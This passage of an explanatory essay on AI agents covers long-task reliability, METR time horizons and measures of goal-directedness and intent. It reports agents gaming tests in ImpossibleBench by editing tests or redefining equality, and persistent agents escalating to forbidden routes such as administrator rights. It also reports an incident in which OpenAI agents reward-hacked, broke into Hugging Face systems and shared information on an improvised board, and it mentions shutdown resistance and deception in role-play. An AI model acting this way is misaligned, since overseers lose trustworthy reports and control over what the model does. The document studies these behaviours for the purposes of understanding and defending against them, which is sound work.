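Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to the model for every move. Each call contains only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, so there is no long history of errors to continue. The system asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, then:

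```
P(one vote picks the right move)  =  1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)
P(all n moves are right)          =  [1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)]^n
```

With p = 0.999, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of completing all the moves, and a lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method could in principle handle much longer tasks at reasonable cost.

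The formula assumes that repeated answers to the same step are independent, but they weren't entirely. The first two answers were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by throwing away any answer that was too long or badly formatted. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones.

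Voting works this well only if it happens at every step. If each vote covers a long chain of steps, two chains are rarely both correct, and the number of samples needed rises exponentially with the length of the chain. This may explain why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting over whole answers helped only slightly.

The result shows that a long task doesn't have to fail because the model makes occasional errors. But the researchers supplied the strategy, that strategy gave one correct next move for each position, and the prompt contained everything needed to find it. None of this is true at step 7 of the disk task. If the agent voted on whether to delete "old_exports", every vote would be based on the same incomplete listing, so even ten votes for deletion would only show what the model tends to do, not whether anyone needs the files.

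### Correcting mistakes

In 2023, Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion, a method in which an agent that fails a task writes a short explanation of what went wrong and reads it before trying again. It improved results on games, question answering and programming. The agent learned that it needed to try again from an outside signal, such as a failed test.

Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review their own answers to reasoning problems without such a signal. Accuracy often fell because the models changed correct answers to wrong ones. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the right answers to decide when the model should stop revising. A model that is usually right has many correct answers to spoil, so even a low rate of false alarms can reduce its accuracy.

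Both results concern older models. Researchers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves, and reasoning models often check and revise their work before answering. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) examined failed runs by a GPT-4 version and a later model, and found that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating the same action. Models still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to seek out information.

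Feedback from the environment remains important because it can contain facts the model doesn't have. An agent may notice that 11 GB is less than 16 GB by rereading its own reasoning, but it needs a new observation to learn that somebody opened a file in "old_exports" yesterday. Feedback is also limited to what it measures. If the only check is whether 20 GB is free, the agent can find out that it hasn't deleted enough, but the check won't show whether it deleted the wrong files.

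### METR's time horizon

Counting steps is a poor way to compare real tasks, because one agent may write a program in a single action while another takes twenty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It runs each agent on a set of tasks, usually six times per task, and fits a curve to the results:

```
P(success on a task of length t)  =  1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)
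```

The value h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. The exponent β sets how steeply success falls for longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon does not measure how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon at about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was very wide, from 5 to 66 hours. A horizon is hard to estimate unless the test contains enough tasks that the model fails, and METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that its enlarged test had relatively few such tasks for the newest models.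 When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 12-hour estimate is therefore about the highest that is still usable on that version of the test, and it is only a rough figure.

METR announced harder tests in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on those that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

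The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. Drew Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

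A 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time on average, but its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR put GPT-5's horizon at the time at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Running the agent again is unlikely to help with the tasks it always fails.

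### Testing a constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple explanation of METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, like a radioactive atom with a fixed chance of decaying. This is the s^n formula with minutes in place of steps. If T50 is the 50% horizon, then:

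```
P(success)  =  (1/2)^(t / T50)
T80 / T50   =  ln(0.8) / ln(0.5)  ≈  0.32
```

The model predicts that an agent can do tasks about a third as long if it has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. METR has measured agents' time horizons at both success rates.

| Prediction or measurement | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Ord's constant failure rate | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (15 and 59 minutes) | 0.25 |
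| Models in Kwa and colleagues' paper | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| Nine of ten leading models in METR's newer data | 0.25 or less |

Ord considered the Claude result close enough, given how noisy the data were. But a gap in the same direction for nearly every model is hard to put down to noise. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve:

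```
P(success)  =  exp(−(t/λ)^k)
```

Here λ sets the time scale, and k determines whether the failure rate falls (k below 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k above 1) as the task goes on. Estimates of k for AI models clustered around 0.6, so Ord concluded that their failure rate falls. For people, k was about 0.37.

The choice of curve matters most for high reliability. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, a constant failure rate implies that it can do tasks of about 10 minutes with 99% reliability. With k = 0.6, those tasks would have to be under 40 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. Ord calls these horizons deeply uncertain. A company that needs an agent to succeed 99 times in 100 can't work out a safe task length from the 50% horizon alone.

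Ord's newer conclusion has a problem that he had already noticed in 2025. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have one of 10 hours. The agent completes 56% of 2-hour tasks and 41% of 4-hour tasks, so it seems to have a 73% chance of getting through the second two hours. The harder tasks have mostly dropped out by then, which makes the agent look as if it becomes more reliable as it works. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that a curve like METR's can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

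Zhao then used METR's repeated runs to test whether the failure rate stays constant as tasks get longer. If it does, two runs of a task should both succeed as often as one run of a task twice as long. If both succeed more often than that, the failure rate rises with length. Zhao found this pattern for all five leading models in METR's older data when comparing runs from separate batches. In the newer data, it appeared for nine of ten leading models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed.

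These results depend on assumptions that researchers can't verify from the data, including that tasks of different lengths have the same mix of hard and easy cases. Zhao also says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting. The negative conclusion, that METR's curve doesn't show agents becoming steadier as they work, is stronger. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to run agents on the same task at several lengths.

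### How persistence becomes a search

After a command fails, the model will propose something else unless it ends the run or reaches a limit. Suppose the agent's command to delete the logs had returned "Permission denied". It might have tried again with administrator rights, changed the owner of the files or moved them to another disk. Each attempt is a reasonable response to the last error, but together they amount to a search for any method that works, including ones the administrator would have forbidden.

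Even an unlikely route becomes likely after enough attempts. If the model has a chance q of trying a particular route at each attempt, then:

```
P(tries it within n attempts)  =  1 − (1 − q)^n
```

If q is 2%, the chance is 18% after 10 attempts and 64% after 50. The true figures could be higher, because each time an ordinary route fails, the model has more reason to try an unusual one. Reinforcement learning may strengthen this tendency, since it rewards agents that keep trying until the test passes.

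People want agents to be persistent. An agent that stopped at the first error message would be of little use for repairing software, where the first attempt often fails. But if there is no acceptable way to do the task, persistence can lead only to failure or to an unacceptable way of doing it.

### ImpossibleBench

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates this situation by changing the tests in two existing programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, so that they contradict the written task. The "one-off" version changes one expected result, for example from 2 to 3. The "conflicting" version adds a second test that requires a different result from the first. No correct program can pass, so the share of tasks an agent passes is its cheating rate.

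A language model wrote the changes. For SWE-bench, the researchers checked them by running the original correct solution and an empty one, and discarded any task that either passed. The agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. Their instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which involve short, self-contained programs. Some agents edited the tests despite the instruction. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, counted how often the test had called it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider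 range of methods.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect in some cases and a small one in others.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before (%) | Cheating after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92 | 1 |
| Stricter instructions | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85 | 33 |
| Stricter instructions | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66 | 54 |
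| Stricter instructions | Conflicting SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55 | 50 |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54 | 9 |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | Conflicting SWE-bench | o3 | 49 | 12 |

The loosest instructions told the model to pass all the tests, so some of the cheating could have come from following them. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time without that phrase. Explicitly telling the model to report a faulty test reduced the cheating, but much more on short programs than on the larger software projects that resemble an agent's usual work.

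Allowing several submissions raised the cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, averaged over all models, a smaller increase than one might expect from the persistence argument. It also raised the success rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%. A single submission can already involve many steps of editing and running code, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of persistence. Still, much of the cheating doesn't depend on a long series of rejected submissions.

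Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating, but it also made the agents worse at the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write code that recognised them. The models date from 2025, so their cheating rates are not a guide to those of current models. The differences between conditions are more informative, because the same model cheated far more or less depending on what its developers told it and what they allowed it to do.

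The option to stop is the most useful of these changes for other kinds of work. Zhong and colleagues told the agents to submit a particular phrase if they found an error in the task, and the harness then ended the run. This option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1 than with the OpenAI models, and it slightly lowered performance on the ordinary tasks. In the full-disk example, the administrator could add a similar instruction to report the shortfall and stop if clearing the logs and caches doesn't free enough space, even if tonight's backup can't run.

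## Goal-directed behaviour and how it is measured

Behaviour is goal-directed if it changes with circumstances in ways that keep bringing about a particular outcome. For example, an agent that tries another way to free disk space each time a command fails appears to be pursuing a goal. Researchers can test whether it is by observing its behaviour, without first settling whether it wants anything.

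### Purpose without a mind

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow defined purpose by what an object does. On their account, purposeful behaviour is directed at a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else, as when a homing torpedo reaches a ship. It often works by negative feedback, in which signals from the target correct the object's course, and a thermostat also fits this description.

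More recent accounts look at cause and effect. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does meet the definition, since it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

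They illustrate this with a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only three times in four, and slips the opposite way the rest of the time:

```
P(cheese | steps right)  =  0.75·0.9 + 0.25·0.1  =  0.70
P(cheese | steps left)   =  0.75·0.1 + 0.25·0.9  =  0.30
```

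A mouse that steps right, towards some cheese, could be trying to get the cheese, or it could just have a habit of stepping right. An experimenter can test this by making the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the opposite way three times in four. Stepping left is then the best way to reach the cheese. If the mouse switches to stepping left after enough trials, its behaviour depends on getting the cheese. The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change, because otherwise its failure to adapt wouldn't show whether it was after the cheese.

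### Four systems put to the test

The same question can be asked of a thermostat, a chess program, a text predictor and the agent with the full disk.

| System | Change in what its actions do | Does its behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The heater now cools the room | No, it keeps switching the heater on as the room gets colder |
| Chess program that searches ahead | Getting checkmated now wins the game | Yes, if somebody enters the new rule |
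| Text predictor | Writing the word "stop" now shuts down a server | No, unless the context mentions it |
| Disk agent | Deleting the logs frees no space | Probably, once it checks the disk |

The thermostat has feedback but fails this stricter test. Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat and its design process together pass, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process adapts when the effects of actions change, but the trained policy usually doesn't, because its weights are frozen. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

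Pretraining does not reward a text predictor for steering events, because its predictions never change the training text. But the predictor can still write goal-directed behaviour for the people it describes. If a story about a burglar mentions that the door has an alarm, the likely continuation changes, because the burglar wants to get in without being caught.

The disk agent's weights are frozen too, but its history grows as it acts. On Linux, deleting a log that a program still has open frees no space until the program closes it. An agent that checked the disk and still saw 4 GB free would probably look for the reason or clear something else, whereas a script that deletes the logs every night would finish without checking. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a person in words that the consequences of an action have changed, and the same is true of a language model. One could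 object that the model only applies the same fixed rule to a longer text. Whether that counts as adapting depends on what the observer treats as the policy.

### The observer's choices

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that an observer cannot decide whether a system is an agent without first making several choices. The observer has to settle where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which causal variables to consider, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Together these choices make up a reference frame, and a different frame can give a different answer.

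The choice of goal causes the most trouble because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat stuck at 20° could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Inferring rewards from behaviour has a similar problem. If every outcome has a reward of zero, every possible behaviour is optimal, so a zero reward is consistent with anything a system does.

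Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. Their main point seems right, and Kenton and colleagues accept it for their own test, which depends on the choice of variables. But Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which is harder to accept. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but observers who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. Some frames are also more useful than others. Crediting the stuck thermostat with a goal doesn't help us predict its behaviour once we know it is stuck. An administrator has a good reason to draw the boundary around both the model and its harness, because together they can delete files.

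### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure of degree, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. It compares predictions based on a goal with random guesses.

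A utility function U assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes closer to the goal. For a single decision d in a situation s, the measure assumes that a system pursuing the goal would choose with these probabilities:

```
π_β(d|s)  =  exp(β·U(s,d)) / Σ_d' exp(β·U(s,d'))
```

The parameter β stands for competence. At β = 0 the system chooses at random, and as β rises it picks the best option more and more reliably. Among all policies that achieve a given average utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. The score uses whichever β predicts the actual behaviour π best:

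```
MEG_U(π)  =  max over β of   E_π [ Σ_t ( log π_β(d_t|s_t) − log(1/n_t) ) ]
```

Here n_t is the number of options at step t, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does. When a task has several decisions, the calculation replaces U(s,d) with a value that also accounts for later utilities.

Suppose another mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Reaching the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it has −1.

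```
predicted chance of going to the cheese  =  e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))  =  0.8  at β = ln 2
average log-probability, using the goal  =  0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2  =  −0.50
average log-probability, guessing        =  ln 0.5                   =  −0.69
MEG                                      =  −0.50 − (−0.69)          =  0.19
```

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its movements are just as predictable from the cheese's location. MacDermott and colleagues say that a minus sign could mark such cases.

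Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for any outcome the system can't affect. It can be higher in tasks with more decisions, because there are more chances to see evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in a small simulated world where the player walks to a target square beside a cliff, and varied the proportion of random moves. The score for reaching the target fell from 2.4 with 10% random moves to almost zero with 90%. For a perfect player, it fell from 37.8 to 21.4 when the target grew from one square to two, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the player was aiming for it.

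One of their theorems shows what the measure can't separate. If a system's decisions affect an outcome T only through something else, S, then:

```
MEG_T  ≤  MEG_S
```

The disk agent can affect tonight's backup only by changing the amount of free space. It will therefore look at least as strongly directed at free space as at a successful backup, even if it frees the space only so that the backup can succeed.

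A system's score depends heavily on which outcome researchers choose to measure. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score when measured against its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that we would learn little from measuring a language model against the text it outputs. If researchers overlook the outcome the system pursues, its score may be misleadingly low. To calculate the score, they must also run other policies in the same environment, which is easy for a grid and hard for a company's network. MEG is best seen as a precise definition that nobody has yet shown to work at the scale of a real agent.

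### Measuring effort separately from ability

An agent can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. MEG gives a low score in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate them by comparing a model's result with the best result its own abilities would allow:

```
GD  =  (R_actual − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)
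```

R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_full is the best average result a system with the same abilities could achieve. Suppose random pairs of blocks make towers of 15 cm on average, and a model would average 17 cm if it used its full measuring ability. If it actually averages 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

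Everitt and colleagues estimated R_full by testing each ability on its own. They used a world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, which a model could measure as often as it liked, although each measurement was slightly off. There were four tasks:

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them |
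| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Also build the two towers, although 20% of actions went wrong at random and text from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance |

For the first task, each model estimated the height of a single block, and its errors were recorded. A simulation then added errors of that size to the blocks' true heights and built a tower from the two that seemed tallest. It repeated this 10,000 times, and R_full was the average height of the towers.

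The study tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but even they seemed to fall short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure more often, and started building anyway. The growing length of the context didn't explain the difference.

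The scores measured how fully each model used its skill. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but the two leading models scored very high on it because they built about as well as they could. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building when that was the only job but did no better than the others on the full task, so it scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it remained far from its estimated best.

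This is useful for separating effort from ability, as long as the model understands how the parts of a task fit together. Otherwise, poor planning looks like lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though for three of the tasks the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A developer may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and the model could stop measuring early for that reason. The researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies, so little can be concluded from the results about the models that power current agents.

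They associate high goal-directedness with danger, because an agent must be strongly directed at a goal before it will use unethical means to reach it. Low goal-directedness is not safe either. An agent that lists a folder's contents once and deletes the folder without checking further makes the same kind of mistake as Gemini 1.5 Pro, with worse consequences.

### Looking for the goal inside the model

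A model that takes a wrong turn in a maze may have lost track of its goal, or it may be heading for the goal but representing its location incorrectly. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by examining a model's internal activity as well as its moves. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model whose weights are public. The model was given the whole maze as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 300 mazes, which ranged from 7 to 15 squares across.

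The share of the model's moves that were the best possible fell from 97% on the smallest mazes to 79% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a preference for one direction. When the model had to fetch a key to open a door, it succeeded every time.

The model did slightly worse when the researchers removed the door and left the key, even though this made the task easier. It picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt didn't always override this.

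The researchers then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified roughly 70% of the squares correctly. It located the model and the goal to within about two squares on average, but was poor at finding walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. That would mean many errors came from an inaccurate internal map of the maze rather than from the lack of a goal.

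This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. If the reconstruction showed what the model was acting on, the model's moves should fit it better than they fit the real maze. They fitted it slightly worse, at 82.5% compared with about 87%. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to picking a single location for the goal when the activity was spread over several. Allowing up to ten candidate locations gave a better fit than the real maze, but it also makes any move more likely to count as right.

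Probes could also predict the model's first move, with 41.5% accuracy just before it started reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. They predicted five moves in a row correctly at most 7.3% of the time, though guessing would achieve only 0.1%. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing one layer at the positions they had probed had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they replaced every layer at once, at certain places in the text. The maze study therefore shows that information about the goal is present in the model, but not yet that it drives the model's moves. The rhyming experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku gave stronger causal evidence, because changing one feature changed the line the model wrote.

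### Where the goals come from

The most visible source of a goal is the prompt. The administrator asked for enough space for tonight's backup, and without that request the agent would have no reason to look at the disk. A prompt can also supply a goal indirectly, for instance by giving the model the role of a fund manager under pressure to make money.

Imitation is another source of goal-directed behaviour. Much of the text used in pretraining was written by people who were trying to get something, and a network that predicts this text well has learned how people pursue goals and which goals they tend to have. The useless key may be a small example of a goal that was not in the prompt.

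Reinforcement learning adds to this by making any behaviour that earned a reward more likely. In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on an incident in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The company reviewed the reasoning and actions in earlier training runs to find out how the behaviour had developed. It found that the models involved had increasingly earned reward in ways the tasks' designers hadn't intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Usually, the agents had found the answers on public websites or in a project's version history. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to access it, copied it and earned a reward for the copy.

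Agents also probed the systems around them more often as training went on. This was most common when they expected a tool or an internet connection that was missing or broken. One agent had to set a particular time for a post on a test website, but the site offered no way to do so. The agent explored the machine, gained administrator rights, changed the time and again received the reward. OpenAI tries to remove faulty tasks but says it can't catch them all at the scale of its training. It also points out that users sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise.

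The same tendency showed up in the tests during which the incident happened. The tests had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. But those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised to share information. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and find the board.

The examples show how the behaviour could have spread, since each one earned a reward that made similar actions more likely. But OpenAI examined its own models after the event, and its chart of the probing covers only part of one training run. OpenAI had no comparable run without the rewarded shortcuts. The models were also becoming more capable during training, which could have increased the probing.

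### Implicit agency or failed instructions

LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes explicit from implicit agency. In explicit agency, developers run a model in a loop that tells it to keep acting until the task is done, so the source of its goal-directed behaviour is visible. Implicit agency is goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not specify. LawZero traces it to imitation and reinforcement learning, and considers it the root cause of several troubling results, including experiments in which models resisted a shutdown. It doubts that developers can reliably suppress such a tendency once training has produced it. LawZero has an interest in this argument because it is developing an alternative called Scientist AI, a system trained to estimate whether statements are true and not to pursue goals. The post leaves the question of whether this design works to a later post.

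LawZero acknowledges that researchers more often describe these results as failures to follow the operator's values or safety instructions. On that reading, the model has no goal beyond the one it was given, but it doesn't respect the limits on how to reach it. This fits some of LawZero's own examples well, such as a study with a prompt instructing models to achieve their goal "at all costs".

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes a related argument about experiments on deception. Someone who reads out a misleading script may deceive the listener, but the strategy came from the script. Similarly, a model that hides an illegal trade while playing a fund manager may be continuing the role it was given. Shkolnikov also counts patterns learned in training as supplied from outside, so he would not call a goal the model's own just because it is missing from the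 prompt. He stresses that the behaviour can be harmful wherever the strategy came from.

OpenAI's findings give some support to both readings. The increase in probing during training suggests that the models learned a tendency and carried it into new tasks. But in preliminary tests, their tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and harness from its public products. A tendency that depends so strongly on its setting is not a fixed drive. The tests don't show how much the wording of the instructions contributed, because the harness changed too.

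The useless key shows how both readings can be true. The model failed to follow its instructions when it left the shortest path, but the instructions don't explain why most of its wrong moves went in one direction. The difference affects what the administrator should fix. If the agent deletes "old_exports" because nobody told it to ask first, adding a sentence to the prompt may be enough. If training has rewarded it for getting past obstacles, it may delete the folder despite that sentence when it runs out of other options, so removing its permission to delete the folder would be safer.

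## What intent requires, and whether these systems have it

Suppose the agent with the full disk deletes "old_exports", and the accounts department loses records it needed. The agent was pursuing free space, but that doesn't mean it intended the loss, or intended anything at all. Philosophers disagree about what an intention is, lawyers recognise several grades of fault, and computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to test for it in a machine.

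### Four accounts of intention

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action can be intentional under one description but not under another. If a man saws a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith, he intentionally saws a plank but doesn't intentionally saw Smith's plank, even though these are the same action. Anscombe's test is whether the question "Why are you doing that?" applies, understood as a request for a reason. If someone asks the man why he is sawing Smith's plank and he answers "I didn't know I was", he rejects the question. She also thought that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves do it.

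Donald Davidson added a causal requirement in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). A reason consists of a desire, or some similar attitude, and a belief that the action would help satisfy it. A person acts for that reason only if the belief and desire caused the action. They must also cause it in the right way. In Davidson's later example, a climber realises he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His belief and desire caused the movement, yet he let go by accident. Davidson gave up hope of stating exactly what "the right way" is.

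Michael Bratman argues in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is a commitment, unlike a belief or a desire. Someone who has decided to fly to Boston on Tuesday stops weighing whether to go, works out how to reach the airport, and turns down a Tuesday meeting in Chicago. She may still change her mind, but she needs a reason to reconsider. Bratman also compares two bomber pilots. One wants to kill civilians to demoralise the enemy. The other wants to destroy a munitions factory and knows that the explosion will kill nearby civilians. If the civilians were about to leave, only the first pilot would need a new plan. This is a good reason to think that only he intends their deaths.

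Daniel Dennett's account has the weakest requirements: a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them is a good way to explain or predict its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, notes that the class of such systems is much wider than the class of persons and includes animals and, on some views, AI systems.

### The law's grades

Criminal law needs finer distinctions, because people can be at fault for results they didn't want. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American criminal statutes, has four grades of fault. The last column applies them to a person who deletes the folder.

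| Grade | State of mind about the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants to bring it about | Deletes the folder to destroy the department's records |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain that it will follow | Wants only the space, but is sure the department will lose records |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Realises that somebody may still need the files, and deletes them anyway |
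| Negligence | Should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't | Never wonders whose files they are |

Purpose is closest to the everyday meaning of intent. Lawyers also speak of indirect intent, which covers side effects that a person foresees as almost certain. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but he indirectly intends their deaths.

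Negligence depends on what someone should have realised. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warnings and prescribes it because he honestly believes it is safe. Under the paper's definition, his blame depends on the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read them. An observer can apply this test without knowing what the doctor wanted or whether he considered the risk.

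### Securing the outcome in advance

The comparison between the two pilots also suggests a formal test. Halpern assumes an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility (EU), and compares its action a with an alternative a'. In the simplest case, with a single outcome O, the agent intended O if both of these hold:

```
EU(a)  >  EU(a')
EU(a)  ≤  EU(a', with O fixed as it would be under a)
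```

In words, the agent preferred a, but it would have had no reason to prefer it if O had been certain anyway.

Suppose the disk agent values having enough space for the backup at +10 and the loss of needed records at −4. Its only alternative to deleting the folder is to message the administrator and wait, which has a value of 0. Deleting the folder takes the files off the disk, which frees the space but also loses the records, so its value is 10 − 4 = 6.

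| What is certain to happen anyway | Value of waiting | Value of deleting | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup has enough space | 10 | 6 | Yes, as its goal |
| The files are off the disk | 6 | 6 | Yes, as the means |
| The department loses its records | −4 | 6 | No, it is a side effect |

An agent that gave the records no weight would get the same three verdicts. The test doesn't distinguish a reluctant agent from an indifferent one, though most people would judge them differently.

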